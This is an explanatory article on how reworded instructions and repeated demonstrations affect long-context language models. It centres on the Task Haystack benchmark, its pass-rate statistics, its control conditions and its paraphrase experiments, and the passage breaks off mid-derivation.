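# How robust long-context language models are to reworded instructions and repeated examples

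## What should stay the same when a prompt is reworded or an example repeated?

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Users steer the model through the prompt, the text it has to continue, which can contain a single question, a few worked examples or several whole books. Long-context models accept prompts of tens of thousands of tokens or more. Researchers call a model robust when its performance does not depend on features of the prompt that make no difference to the task, such as the exact wording of the instruction or how many times the same example appears.

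Consistency matters to users because they rarely word a request the same way twice. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval software maker Chroma, points out that they also seldom supply the exact keywords of the passage they need. Their long prompts often contain duplicates too, as when every reply in an email thread quotes the earlier messages.

### A prompt, piece by piece

The following prompt asks a model to sort product reviews.

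```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The kettle boils in two minutes and looks good.
Answer: positive

Review: The lid broke within a week.
Answer: negative

Review: Quieter than my old one, and it pours without dripping.
Answer:
```

The top line is the task instruction, which tells the model what to do. Below it are two demonstrations, each an input with its correct output. The prompt ends after a third review, the test input, and the model should continue with "positive".

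In-context learning (ICL) means doing a task in this way, from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, sorted prompts by their number of demonstrations, or shots. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction only, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, which for GPT-3 typically meant 10 to 100. By that count the kettle prompt is two-shot. Xu, Ye and Ren (2024), in *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*, count shots per answer class instead, so for them the same prompt would be one-shot: one positive example, one negative. They write a prompt as

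p = d ⊕ x₁ ⊕ y₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₖ ⊕ yₖ

where d is the instruction, each x an input, each y its correct output, and ⊕ just sets one piece of text after another. The model gets p followed by the test input.

In-context learning (ICL) doesn't change the model's weights, so "learning" is a generous word for it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) allows that ICL may be a form of pattern completion. If so, it matters a great deal whether the pattern is in the task or only in the wording, and experiments with reworded and repeated text are one way to find out.

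Software splits a prompt into tokens, rather than words, before the model receives it. The kettle prompt comes to roughly sixty tokens. The split can depend on details that no human reader would notice. Xu and colleagues note that "World" may be a different token when it has a space in front of it. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. Chroma gives a window of one million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 and ten million for Llama 4 a year later.

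### Attention

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. Attention passes information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a set of shares, adding up to one, over the tokens available to it, then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. At the final colon of the kettle prompt, where a label has to come next, large shares might go to the two earlier labels or to the words about dripping. In most language models attention is causal, which means that each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The reviews therefore can't affect how the model processes the instruction above them, while the final colon can receive information from the whole prompt. When a demonstration is repeated, the later copy can receive information from the earlier one, but it doesn't change how the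 model processes anything above it, including the earlier copy.

### Rewording the instruction

Here is the prompt again with a different top line.

```
Read the review and say if the opinion in it is positive or negative.

Review: The kettle boils in two minutes and looks good.
Answer: positive

Review: The lid broke within a week.
Answer: negative

Review: Quieter than my old one, and it pours without dripping.
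Answer:
```

A paraphrase is a rewording intended to keep the task exactly the same. A model that uses its context well should reach about the same accuracy (the share of test inputs it gets right) with either version, because neither the demonstrations nor the correct answer has changed. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, sets a stricter requirement that the outputs for a prompt x and the transformed prompt T(x) should be equivalent whenever the transformation T preserves the meaning of the request.

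More than accuracy should stay the same, because equal accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. A model that labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly under both wordings may have got the same 80 right each time, or it may have lost ten and gained ten others. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found many such changes when they reworded the questions themselves, rather than a task instruction, in four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Across 13 models, accuracy typically moved by five points or less, yet up to 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

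Both versions of the requirement depend on a true paraphrase, which is harder to write than it seems. "Say whether the product is good or bad" changes the subject from the customer's opinion of the kettle to the kettle itself. The correct answers can differ, as when a customer writes that the switch has failed twice but she loves the kettle anyway. The labels "good" and "bad" also contradict the demonstrations. "Describe how the customer feels" no longer limits the answer to two words. A model that scores worse after changes like these may only be following the new instruction.

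Researchers use filters to guard against such drift in meaning. Faghih and colleagues had one model write rewordings and threw out those that shared too many words with the original. They then kept a rewording only if a language model judged that it asked for exactly the same information and a separate classifier found that each version implied the other. People who checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed in 92 to 98% of cases that the two questions asked the same thing. Bad paraphrases alone are therefore unlikely to account for flips on the scale of 23%.

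Whole instructions seem harder to match in meaning than single questions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined rewordings of the prompts that tell one model how to grade another's output. Pairs of prompts averaged 0.93 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. Human annotators rated whether two prompts required the same task, and their ratings averaged only 76 out of 100. The paper counts this as highly equivalent, which may be right, but some annotators evidently saw differences that the automatic measure missed.

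### Copying the demonstrations

For the other change the original instruction returns, and the pair of demonstrations appears twice.

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The kettle boils in two minutes and looks good.
Answer: positive

Review: The lid broke within a week.
Answer: negative

Review: The kettle boils in two minutes and looks good.
Answer: positive

Review: The lid broke within a week.
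Answer: negative

Review: Quieter than my old one, and it pours without dripping.
Answer:
```

We would expect accuracy not to fall here, because the copies add nothing new and everything the model could use before is still there. It matters that both examples in the pair were copied. If only the example of the kettle that boils in two minutes had been repeated, the prompt would contain two positive examples and one negative, which changes its content as well as its length. Whether a copy should count as further evidence is a separate question.

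Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) shared this expectation and tested it in *Same Task, More Tokens*, using repeated facts rather than repeated demonstrations. They gave five models true-or-false questions that depended on two short paragraphs, then repeated the paragraphs in alternation until a prompt of about 250 tokens had grown to about 3,000. Accuracy fell even though the prompts contained nothing irrelevant to distract the model and nothing to search for, a setup the paper calls artificial and "arguably the best case scenario of long inputs". It is less clear how many models declined, because the paper's text reports a decline in all of them and the caption to its chart only in some, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less affected.

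Repeating an example also lengthens the prompt, and length alone can lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to the repetition itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took problems that models solve well, put the necessary information at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with irrelevant text. Separately, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without an error, but its accuracy in solving them had dropped by 24.2%. In one example, a model had to find x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, with 25,000 blank spaces inserted before the question. It repeated all three statements correctly and wrote that x2 equals 100, but then wrote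 that it did not have the value of x2.

The effect varies widely. When the filler was blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks. With the same filler, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions at the greatest length, while Gemini gained between 6 and 9 points on school mathematics. These models date from 2024, and the figures may not hold for their successors. Still, a loss after copying has at least two possible causes, and a comparison with the short original cannot separate them.

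### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Developers have long used a simpler check on whether a model can use a long prompt, the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one fact (the needle) in long irrelevant text and asks the model for it. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) traces the test to two versions. Mohtashami and Jaggi hid a pass key among a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, repeated many times. Greg Kamradt's version hides a remark about the best thing to do in San Francisco, commonly among essays by the investor Paul Graham.

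The tester varies the length of the text and the depth of the needle, and charts the score for each combination. The charts in *LLM Context Length Testing* cover 15 depths and 15 lengths for a GPT-4 model with a 128,000-token window. The model's recall began to fall in long prompts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Scores soon rose, and Xu and colleagues recorded pass rates from 95.3 to 100% when they ran the San Francisco version on eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

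A near-perfect score shows that a model can find a fact and copy it, but the wording of the test makes the fact easy to find. The prompt printed in *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) ends with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", and the needle begins with the same nine words. A model only has to find those words earlier in the prompt and copy what follows. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) calls this forward retrieval and gives it as one reason high scores may overestimate what models can do with long prompts.

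Copying alone can't solve the kettle prompt. "Answer:" appears twice before the end, followed once by "positive" and once by "negative", so copying produces a label but can't determine which label is right. To choose the right one, the model has to relate a new review to the task.

Harder variants of the test support this. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept the haystack but added multiple needles, chains of variables to trace (such as X2 = X1, X3 = X2) and lists in which the model must find the most frequent words. It tested 17 models with claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all scored almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but their scores on the full set of tasks fell sharply as prompts grew longer. The pass mark was only the score of a small older model, Llama2-7B, on prompts of 4,000 tokens, yet just half of the models stayed above it at 32,000.

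The plain needle test gives almost no evidence about robustness to rewording, because a model can pass it whether it finds text purely by matching words or by meaning. It gives slightly more evidence about repetition. The filler in the pass-key version repeats the same few sentences, and the models that Hsieh and colleagues examined handled that version almost without error, so repeated filler does not prevent copying. Finding out whether repeated demonstrations harm a task such as sorting reviews requires a test like Task Haystack, in which the hidden item is a task to perform.

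## How does Task Haystack measure context use, and what did it find?

Task Haystack places one task among many others in a long prompt and compares a model's accuracy on it with its accuracy when the prompt is short. Xu and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. They call the long prompt Lifelong ICL, after lifelong learning, the study of how a model can learn one task after another. Models that learn by changing their weights tend to lose earlier tasks as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In Lifelong ICL, the weights never change and the earlier task is still in the prompt word for word, so any loss of accuracy must come from how the model uses the prompt.

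### Building the long prompt

The kettle prompt, which has one instruction and its demonstrations, is an example of Single-task ICL. To turn it into Lifelong ICL, a tester writes similar prompts for other tasks, joins all of them in random order, and repeats the instruction for the task under test at the end, followed by the test input. With three tasks, the result might look like this.

```
Decide whether the text message is spam.

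Message: You have won a free cruise. Reply YES to claim it.
Answer: spam

Message: Running late, start without me.
Answer: not spam

Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The kettle boils in two minutes and looks good.
Answer: positive

Review: The lid broke within a week.
Answer: negative

Decide whether the headline is clickbait.

Headline: You will never guess what this dentist keeps in his garage
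Answer: clickbait

Headline: Council approves new bus route
Answer: not clickbait

Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: Quieter than my old one, and it pours without dripping.
Answer:
```

The instruction about reviews appears twice. The copy at the end specifies which of the three tasks the model should do, and it is identical to the line above the demonstrations the model needs for that task.

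Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ stand for the three short prompts, and let d₂ be the instruction about reviews. The two conditions are then

Single-task ICL: ŷ = LM(x | p₂)

Lifelong ICL: ŷ = LM(x | p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ ⊕ d₂)

where x is the test input, ŷ is the model's answer and the bar means "given". For n tasks, the tester draws a random order a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and joins the short prompts in that order. Adding a different instruction at the end tests a different task, so one long prompt can serve for all n.

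Both conditions contain p₂ in full, so badly chosen demonstrations or a hard task would lower accuracy in both. Xu and colleagues therefore need to assume only that a model should do no worse with the long prompt than with the short one, not that it should reach any particular accuracy.

### Tasks, models and prompt lengths

The benchmark has 64 English classification tasks from public datasets. The tasks include sorting news by topic, spotting puns and logical fallacies, and judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing. Each task has fewer than 20 possible answers and inputs shorter than 1,000 tokens, so that no single task fills the context window. Each also has 100 test inputs. The model's answer is the allowed label it gives the highest probability.

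Xu and colleagues lengthened the prompt in two ways. In the main experiments, they used 16 tasks and raised the number of shots from one to eight per answer class, which lengthened the prompt from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a second series, they used two shots and raised the number of tasks from 8 to 64, which lengthened it from about 4,000 to 25,000 tokens. Many of the models could accept much longer prompts, but the computing budget limited the length.

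ICL accuracy can vary a lot with the choice and order of demonstrations, so the study used five random orders of the tasks and five random samples of demonstrations for each task. For each model and number of shots, the 16 tasks give 400 accuracy scores for the long prompt (16 × 5 × 5) and 80 for the short ones (16 × 5).

Eleven of the 14 models have open weights and 6 to 70 billion parameters. The other three, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are closed. All 14 date from 2024 or earlier.

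### The pass rate

For each task in each of the five orders, the model has five accuracy scores from the long prompt and five from the short prompt. The scores are paired because each sample of demonstrations appears once in each condition. Xu and colleagues apply a paired t-test, which compares the average difference within the pairs with how much the differences vary. The model fails if its accuracy is significantly lower with the long prompt at the 5% level, and passes otherwise. Sixteen tasks in five orders give 80 results, and the pass rate is the share of them that are passes.

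The test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √5)

where d̄ is the mean of the five differences and s is their standard deviation. With five pairs, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires t to be larger than 2.776 in either direction. A drop therefore counts only if it exceeds 2.776 × s / √5, or about 1.24 standard deviations. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean drop must be larger than about 2.5 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the drop must be larger than 6.2.

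A model can thus fail a task because of a small, consistent loss but pass another despite a larger loss that varies between samples. For example, a model that loses 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 points on the five samples of one task has a mean loss of 3 points, and it fails because the losses hardly vary. On another task, it loses 12, 9, 7 and 0 points and gains 3 on the last sample. Its mean loss is 5 points, but it passes because the differences vary so much that the mean loss would have to exceed 7.8 points for it to fail.

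A pass is therefore weak evidence that performance did not drop. If the true average drop on a task equals one standard deviation of the differences, and the differences are normally distributed, a t-test on five pairs will detect it only about 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more samples would make the results more reliable.

They also discuss the opposite error, counting a chance drop as a real one. Some errors of this kind are expected across many significance tests, and they ran 80 for every pass rate. They tried two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction makes each test much stricter, so it would miss more real drops and inflate the pass rates. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, they write, may make comparisons between models unfair, presumably because its cut-off for one task depends on the model's results on all the others. They kept the uncorrected tests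 and expected the qualitative conclusions to hold.

A model that did equally well with both prompts would still score significantly worse with the long one in about 2.5% of tests, or two of the 80 verdicts. The main results show far more failures than that. A bigger worry is that the 80 verdicts aren't independent. All five orders of a task are compared with the same five short-prompt scores, so if those scores were high by chance, the model could fail that task five times.

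Xu and colleagues warn that a weak model can pass easily, because if it does badly with both prompts, its accuracy has little room to fall. One version of Llama-2-7B, with a window of 80,000 tokens, had a pass rate of 100% even though it got only 47.6% right with one-shot short prompts and 60.0% with the long prompt. They suspect the reason is that it wasn't trained to follow instructions. They recommend reading the pass rate together with accuracy.

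The pass rate also doesn't measure the size of a loss. In a supplementary four-shot experiment on another set of 16 tasks, Mistral-7B's score fell from 72.3% to 69.7%, and it passed 52.5% of the time. On the same tasks, Llama-3.2-1B's score fell more than four times as far, from 57.9% to 46.3%, yet it passed 62.5% of the time.

Improving a model can lower its pass rate, because its long-prompt scores are judged against its own short-prompt scores. Xu and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-3.1-70B with the version trained to follow instructions. At eight shots, the instruction-trained version was more accurate with short prompts (86.9% against 85.2%) and practically equal with the long one (83.2% against 83.3%), but its pass rate was 67.5%, against 80.0% for the base version. Xu and colleagues suggest that later training on mostly short texts may weaken a model's handling of long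 ones. In these figures, though, long-prompt accuracy stayed about the same while short-prompt accuracy improved.

### Main results

The table gives eight-shot results, with prompts of about 32,000 tokens, for the 12 models that have a score at that length. The last column gives scores on the San Francisco needle test for the models tested on it.

| Model | Accuracy, short prompt | Accuracy, long prompt | Pass rate | Needle test |
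|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 89.1% | 88.8% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 83.3% | 80.0% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.9% | 81.6% | 80.0% | – |
| Llama-2-7B (80k window) | 59.8% | 61.5% | 76.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 70.1% | 57.5% | 100% |
| FILM-7B | 80.8% | 74.9% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Yi-34B | 78.2% | 72.6% | 53.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7% | 75.7% | 51.2% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% | 74.2% | 47.5% | 95.3% |
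| Yi-9B | 80.0% | 72.9% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Command-R-35B | 80.5% | 75.3% | 41.2% | – |
| Yi-6B | 75.5% | 57.7% | 38.8% | 100% |

Eight of the ten open-weight models in the table have pass rates below 60%. (The paper's text counts nine of eleven, although one version of Llama-2-7B has no score at this length.) In the needle test, Yi-6B found the sentence about San Francisco every time, but its accuracy on the 16 tasks fell by almost 18 points when the demonstrations for those tasks were part of a long prompt.

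GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had higher average accuracy with the long prompt than with the short ones, because their gains on some tasks outweighed their losses on others. Averaged over the four prompt lengths in the main results, each model passed about 85% of the time. GPT-4o handled the long prompt well overall, but a user who needs a task on which it fails can't rely on its average accuracy.

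A model's pass rate in the table can fall even when its accuracy in the long prompt holds steady. Mistral-7B's accuracy in the long prompt stayed between 74.2 and 74.8% from one shot to eight, but its pass rate fell from 91.2 to 47.5% because the standard, its accuracy from short prompts, rose from 73.9 to 80.3%. FILM-7B and the two larger Yi models show nearly the same pattern. These models didn't do worse as the long prompt grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They gained almost nothing from the extra demonstrations in it, although the same demonstrations clearly helped them in a short prompt.

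The second series of experiments fits this interpretation. It kept the number of shots at two and raised the number of tasks from 8 to 64. Mistral-7B's pass rate fell from 80.0% to 75.6%, while Llama-3-70B's rose from 45.0% to 70.3%. The comparison is rough because the set of tasks differs at each context length, but neither model shows the steep decline seen in the main series.

The position of the demonstrations in the prompt also mattered. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* trained FILM-7B to use information from anywhere in a long prompt, but the model was still vulnerable once the prompt exceeded 12,000 tokens, particularly when the relevant demonstrations were in the first three quarters.

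Nobody appears to have published a run of Task Haystack on newer models. In July 2026 the project page of Xu and colleagues still listed 12 models from the original study. The final version of their paper adds results for three small models from later in 2024 on the supplementary set of 16 tasks. The best of them, GPT-4o-mini, passed between 80.0 and 85.0% of the time and had almost the same accuracy with both kinds of prompt. The gap between GPT-4o and the open-weight models of its day suggests that later models may do better still.

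The closest substitute, *Haystack Engineering* (2025), uses a different task. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on finding information among distracting passages retrieved by search systems. The models handled a long, noisy prompt better in a single round than over several rounds of reasoning, where even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misled by their own earlier output. This suggests that models newer than those of 2024 still get distracted, at least when they have to work in several rounds. It doesn't show whether a current model would lose the benefit of demonstrations in a prompt like the one above.

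### Tasks that models learn from the examples

Many of the 16 tasks come from well-known datasets that a model may have been trained on. Such a model could classify reviews, for example, from the instruction alone and pass the test without using the demonstrations. Other tasks may be too hard to learn from a few examples. The model then has low accuracy with either prompt, and it also passes.

Xu and colleagues therefore split the tasks for each model. They counted a task as learned from examples if the model did significantly better on it with four shots than with one in the short prompt. Mistral-7B passed 36.0% of the time on its five such tasks and 81.8% of the time on the other eleven. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the pass rates were 44.0% and 70.9%. Ten of the 12 models in this analysis had a lower pass rate on the tasks they learned from examples, so Xu and colleagues suspected that the overall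 pass rates overstate how well the models use context.

This is probably the most informative result in the study, because these are the only tasks on which the test clearly depends on using the demonstrations. However, some models had very few such tasks (FILM-7B had two, giving ten verdicts), and the way tasks were selected makes failure slightly more likely. A task is more likely to qualify if its four-shot score from the short prompt was high by luck, and the long prompt then has to match that score. Such luck seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as Mistral-7B's.

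GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, passing 96.7% of the time on the six tasks it learned from examples and 76.0% on the other ten, where more demonstrations had made no significant difference even in a short prompt. So the strongest model in the study seldom lost what it learned from demonstrations. Most of its failures were on the other ten tasks, so something other than missing the relevant examples must account for many of them.

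The models also fail on different tasks. Mistral-7B often did better with the long prompt on a task about recognising bragging, while FILM-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo failed the same task in all five orders. Mistral-7B and FILM-7B failed a task about insincere questions every time, yet GPT-4o often did better on it with the long prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on different tasks and that the long prompt may shift the probabilities a model gives to the labels, but they tested neither explanation.

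### What the controls isolate

A model might lose accuracy in the long prompt because the relevant demonstrations are far from the end, because other text distracts it, or because it handles any long input poorly. To separate these causes, Xu and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time. They ran these controlled experiments on Mistral-7B and FILM-7B, using 16 tasks, four shots, and prompts of about 16,000 tokens.

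In these controls, the ordinary Lifelong ICL prompt is called Recall. Replay adds a second copy of the tested task's demonstrations just before the test. Remove takes that task's instruction and demonstrations out of the long prompt, leaving only the other 15 tasks above the final instruction. Random puts Paul Graham essays in front of the short prompt until it is about as long as Recall.

The next table orders the results from least to most help. The values for Remove and Replay are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

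| Prompt | Mistral-7B | FILM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and test input only (zero-shot) | 68.1% | 71.1% |
| Remove: the other 15 tasks | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Recall: all 16 tasks | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Replay: all 16 tasks, with the tested one again at the end | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Single-task ICL | 78.6% | 79.6% |

In the Remove condition, taking the relevant demonstrations out of the long prompt lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for Mistral-7B and 4.1 for FILM-7B, so both models find and use those demonstrations to some extent. The benefit is much smaller than in the short prompt, where the same demonstrations raised accuracy above the zero-shot level by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B and 8.5 for FILM-7B.

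The Remove setting also shows that demonstrations of other tasks can help. With demonstrations of 15 unrelated tasks and none of the tested task, Mistral-7B scored 3.4 points above zero-shot, while FILM-7B gained almost nothing. Mistral-7B may have picked up the general format, in which a short label follows each input, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Xu and colleagues use the Replay control to measure recency bias, a tendency to rely on whatever comes last in the prompt. Replay raised accuracy by 1.6 points for Mistral-7B and 2.9 for FILM-7B, closing about 40% and 70% of the gap between Recall and Single-task ICL. Distance from the end of the prompt is thus part of the problem, but Replay doesn't isolate its effect, because the demonstrations now appear twice and the repetition itself could help. Moving the only copy to the end would have avoided this.

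In the Random setting, accuracy fell even though the complete short prompt comes last, after the essays, so distance cannot be the cause. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to distraction, but the essays also make the prompt much longer, and Du and colleagues found losses even when the filler was blank space. The Random setting can't separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of length, so Xu and colleagues added a control called Repeat, which fills the space with copies of the relevant demonstrations.

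Other tasks may do more harm than essays, because the model can mistake their rules for ones that apply. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) analyses this mathematically for several tasks in one prompt. More examples reduce random error, but when the tasks differ, they also pull the prediction towards the other tasks. In experiments with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than Mistral-7B, the error on later tasks peaked at an intermediate prompt length and then fell. Error was lower on tasks that resembled earlier ones. The same mechanism could explain why a long prompt helps on some tasks in Task Haystack and hurts on others, though nobody has shown that this happens in the larger models.

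A small experiment also points to interference. Xu and colleagues randomly mixed the demonstrations of all 16 tasks, each with its own instruction above it, instead of keeping each task's demonstrations together. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.1%, and FILM-7B's from 75.4% to 74.7%.

These differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars. They come from two 7-billion-parameter models, one developed from the other, so the share of the loss due to each cause could be quite different in other models.

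The controls also gave less clear results when Xu and colleagues repeated them with 64 tasks and two shots, because all the gaps between conditions shrank. Mistral-7B reached about the same accuracy in Recall, Replay and Remove, so neither the presence of the relevant demonstrations nor their distance from the end of the prompt made a measurable difference. Xu and colleagues attribute this to having fewer shots, which leaves less to gain from any one task's demonstrations.

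This result also weakens the pass rate as a measure of context use. In the same setting, with 64 tasks and two shots, Mistral-7B passed 75.6% of the time, well above its 47.5% in the main results, even though deleting the relevant demonstrations from its long prompt did not change its average accuracy much. To claim that a model uses its context, a tester needs both a high pass rate and a clear drop in accuracy in the Remove condition.

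### Restoring accuracy with retrieval

As one remedy, Xu and colleagues used a retriever, a program that picks out the text most relevant to a query, to select one of the 16 short prompts. The model then received only that prompt, the instruction and the test input. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 74.8% with the long prompt to 79.0%, and FILM-7B's rose from 75.4% to 80.1%. Both of the higher accuracies are slightly above Single-task ICL, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

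The demonstrations were therefore good enough for the models to learn from, and the loss arises when the models have to use them inside the long prompt. A model may fail to find the right demonstrations among the others, or it may find them but use them less well because of everything else in the prompt. Retrieval removes both difficulties, so the distinction may not matter to a practical user. Xu and colleagues recommend filtering or retrieval where needed, rather than putting everything into the context window.

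The retriever had an easier job than the model because it received the 16 prompts already separated. Both also benefited because the final instruction repeated, word for word, the one above the relevant demonstrations. Xu and colleagues removed this advantage for the model in another control, Paraphrase, which rewords the final instruction.

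## What happens when the instruction is reworded?

In Recall, the ordinary long prompt of Task Haystack, a model could match the final instruction to the identical sentence earlier in the prompt and follow the examples below it, without understanding the instruction. The Paraphrase setting prevents this exact matching by rewording the final instruction.

### The Paraphrase setting

Xu and colleagues wrote two versions of every instruction by hand. The original, d, stays above the demonstrations, and the paraphrase, d′, replaces the copy at the end. For the kettle reviews, the prompt might look like this.

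```
[instructions and demonstrations for other tasks]

Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The kettle boils in two minutes and looks good.
Answer: positive

Review: The lid broke within a week.
Answer: negative

[instructions and demonstrations for other tasks]

Read the review and say if the opinion in it is positive or negative.

Review: Quieter than my old one, and it pours without dripping.
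Answer:
```

In the formula for Lifelong ICL with three tasks, d₂′ replaces d₂ at the end:

Paraphrase: ŷ = LM(x | p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ ⊕ d₂′)

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison on Mistral-7B and FILM-7B, first with 16 tasks and four shots, then with 64 tasks and two shots. The table also gives accuracy in the Remove condition, where the long prompt has no demonstrations of the tested task.

| Prompt | Mistral-7B, 16 tasks | FILM-7B, 16 tasks | Mistral-7B, 64 tasks | FILM-7B, 64 tasks |
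|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.8% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Paraphrase | 73.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| Remove | 71.5% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 68.6% |

Rewording the final instruction lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 1.1 points with 16 tasks, and by 0.6 and 0.1 points with 64. The 16 tasks have 1,600 test inputs in total, so a drop of 0.9 points means about 14 more wrong answers.

Chance could produce a difference of that size. Suppose a rewording changes whether the model is right on 10% of the inputs, with gains and losses equally likely. In a single run over 1,600 inputs, the average would typically move by about 0.8 points (√(0.1/1600) ≈ 0.008). The 10% figure is not extreme, since Faghih and colleagues saw up to 23% of answers flip when they reworded questions. Averaging over several samples of demonstrations makes the result more reliable, but we can't tell by how much without error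 bars. All four comparisons show a loss, which is evidence against pure chance. It is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because FILM-7B is a descendant of Mistral-7B and both models received the same paraphrases.

The average is also a poor guide to single tasks. If one paraphrase out of 16 lowered the score on its task by 14 points and the other 15 had no effect, the average would fall by 0.9 points. It could also fall by 0.9 points if half the paraphrases raised scores and the other half lowered them slightly more.

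### Do models look for the identical instruction?

Xu and colleagues conclude that models find the relevant demonstrations by "retrieving identical instructions in the context", and that the models mainly match patterns rather than understand the instructions more deeply. In their conference poster, they also take the sensitivity to paraphrases as a sign that models lack deeper understanding.

With 16 tasks, paraphrasing the instruction lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for Mistral-7B and 1.1 for FILM-7B, compared with 3.3 and 4.1 points under Remove. Both models therefore kept roughly three quarters of the benefit of the demonstrations without an identical instruction to match. If they could find the demonstrations only through the identical sentence, accuracy would have fallen to about the level of Remove. An exact copy may help, but these figures don't support the claim that models mainly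 depend on it.

These results don't show that the models understood the paraphrase either. Only the instruction changes, so the test input still has the same template as the relevant demonstrations, such as "Review:" followed by "Answer:". A paraphrase is also likely to repeat important words, as the one above does with "review", "positive" and "negative". A model that matches single words rather than whole sentences could still use these cues to find the relevant demonstrations.

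The explanation fits the results with 64 tasks less well. Mistral-7B did no better there with the relevant demonstrations than without them, so failing to find them should not have lowered its accuracy on average. But its accuracy with the paraphrase was 68.7%, lower than in either of the other conditions. If that small drop is real, it probably has another cause.

Accuracy may drop because the paraphrases are worse instructions. Xu and colleagues print the original instruction and its paraphrase for a task about sorting news articles, and the paraphrase lists the four topics in a different order. A human reader would hardly notice, but a model may be more likely to choose an option because of its place in the list. Even a small shift in probability can change the answer when two labels are almost equally likely. A paraphrase can also be vaguer than the original, or less like the instructions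 in the model's training data. In all these cases, accuracy would drop even if the model had no trouble finding the demonstrations.

### The missing short prompt

Of the eight settings that Xu and colleagues list in their summary of the controlled experiments, only Paraphrase uses the second wording, and its prompt is long. These settings therefore don't show how good the second wording is on its own. To find out, a tester would have to try it in a short prompt with only one set of demonstrations.

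Let L(d) and L(d′) be the accuracy with the long prompt when it ends with the original instruction and with the paraphrase, and let S(d) and S(d′) be the same for the short prompt. The extra loss in the long prompt is

E = (L(d) − L(d′)) − (S(d) − S(d′))

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show how the same loss in the long prompt can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Prompt (invented figures) | Original | Paraphrase | Loss |
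|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 75% | 73% | 2 points |
| Short, if the paraphrase is a worse instruction | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Short, if the paraphrase is equally good | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

If the paraphrase also lowers the short prompt's score by 2 points, E is zero, and the loss has nothing to do with the long prompt. If the short prompt's score doesn't change, E is 2 points, and the paraphrase does harm only when the task's demonstrations appear among those of other tasks.

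The short prompt, Single-task ICL, has only one instruction, above the demonstrations, so replacing it with d′ would not reproduce the mismatch between two wordings. A closer comparison keeps d above the demonstrations and adds either d or d′ before the test input. The long prompt then differs from the short one only in the other tasks and the length they add.

Measuring E also takes more data than measuring a single loss, because E is calculated from four accuracies, each with its own error. If those errors were independent and each accuracy had a standard error of 0.5 points, the standard error of E would be 1 point, about as large as the loss that Xu and colleagues found. Using the same test inputs and demonstrations in all four conditions would reduce the standard error of E.

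A clearly positive E would not prove that the model searches for identical text. The demonstrations helped Mistral-7B and FILM-7B much less in the long prompt than in the short one, so the models may have relied more on the final instruction there. A poorly worded instruction would then hurt performance more in the long prompt, whether or not it matched any earlier text.

Changing the upper instruction as well would separate the two explanations. Write A(u, v) for accuracy with the long prompt when wording u stands above the relevant demonstrations and wording v at the end. The benefit of having the same wording in both places is

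M = ½[A(d, d) + A(d′, d′)] − ½[A(d, d′) + A(d′, d)]

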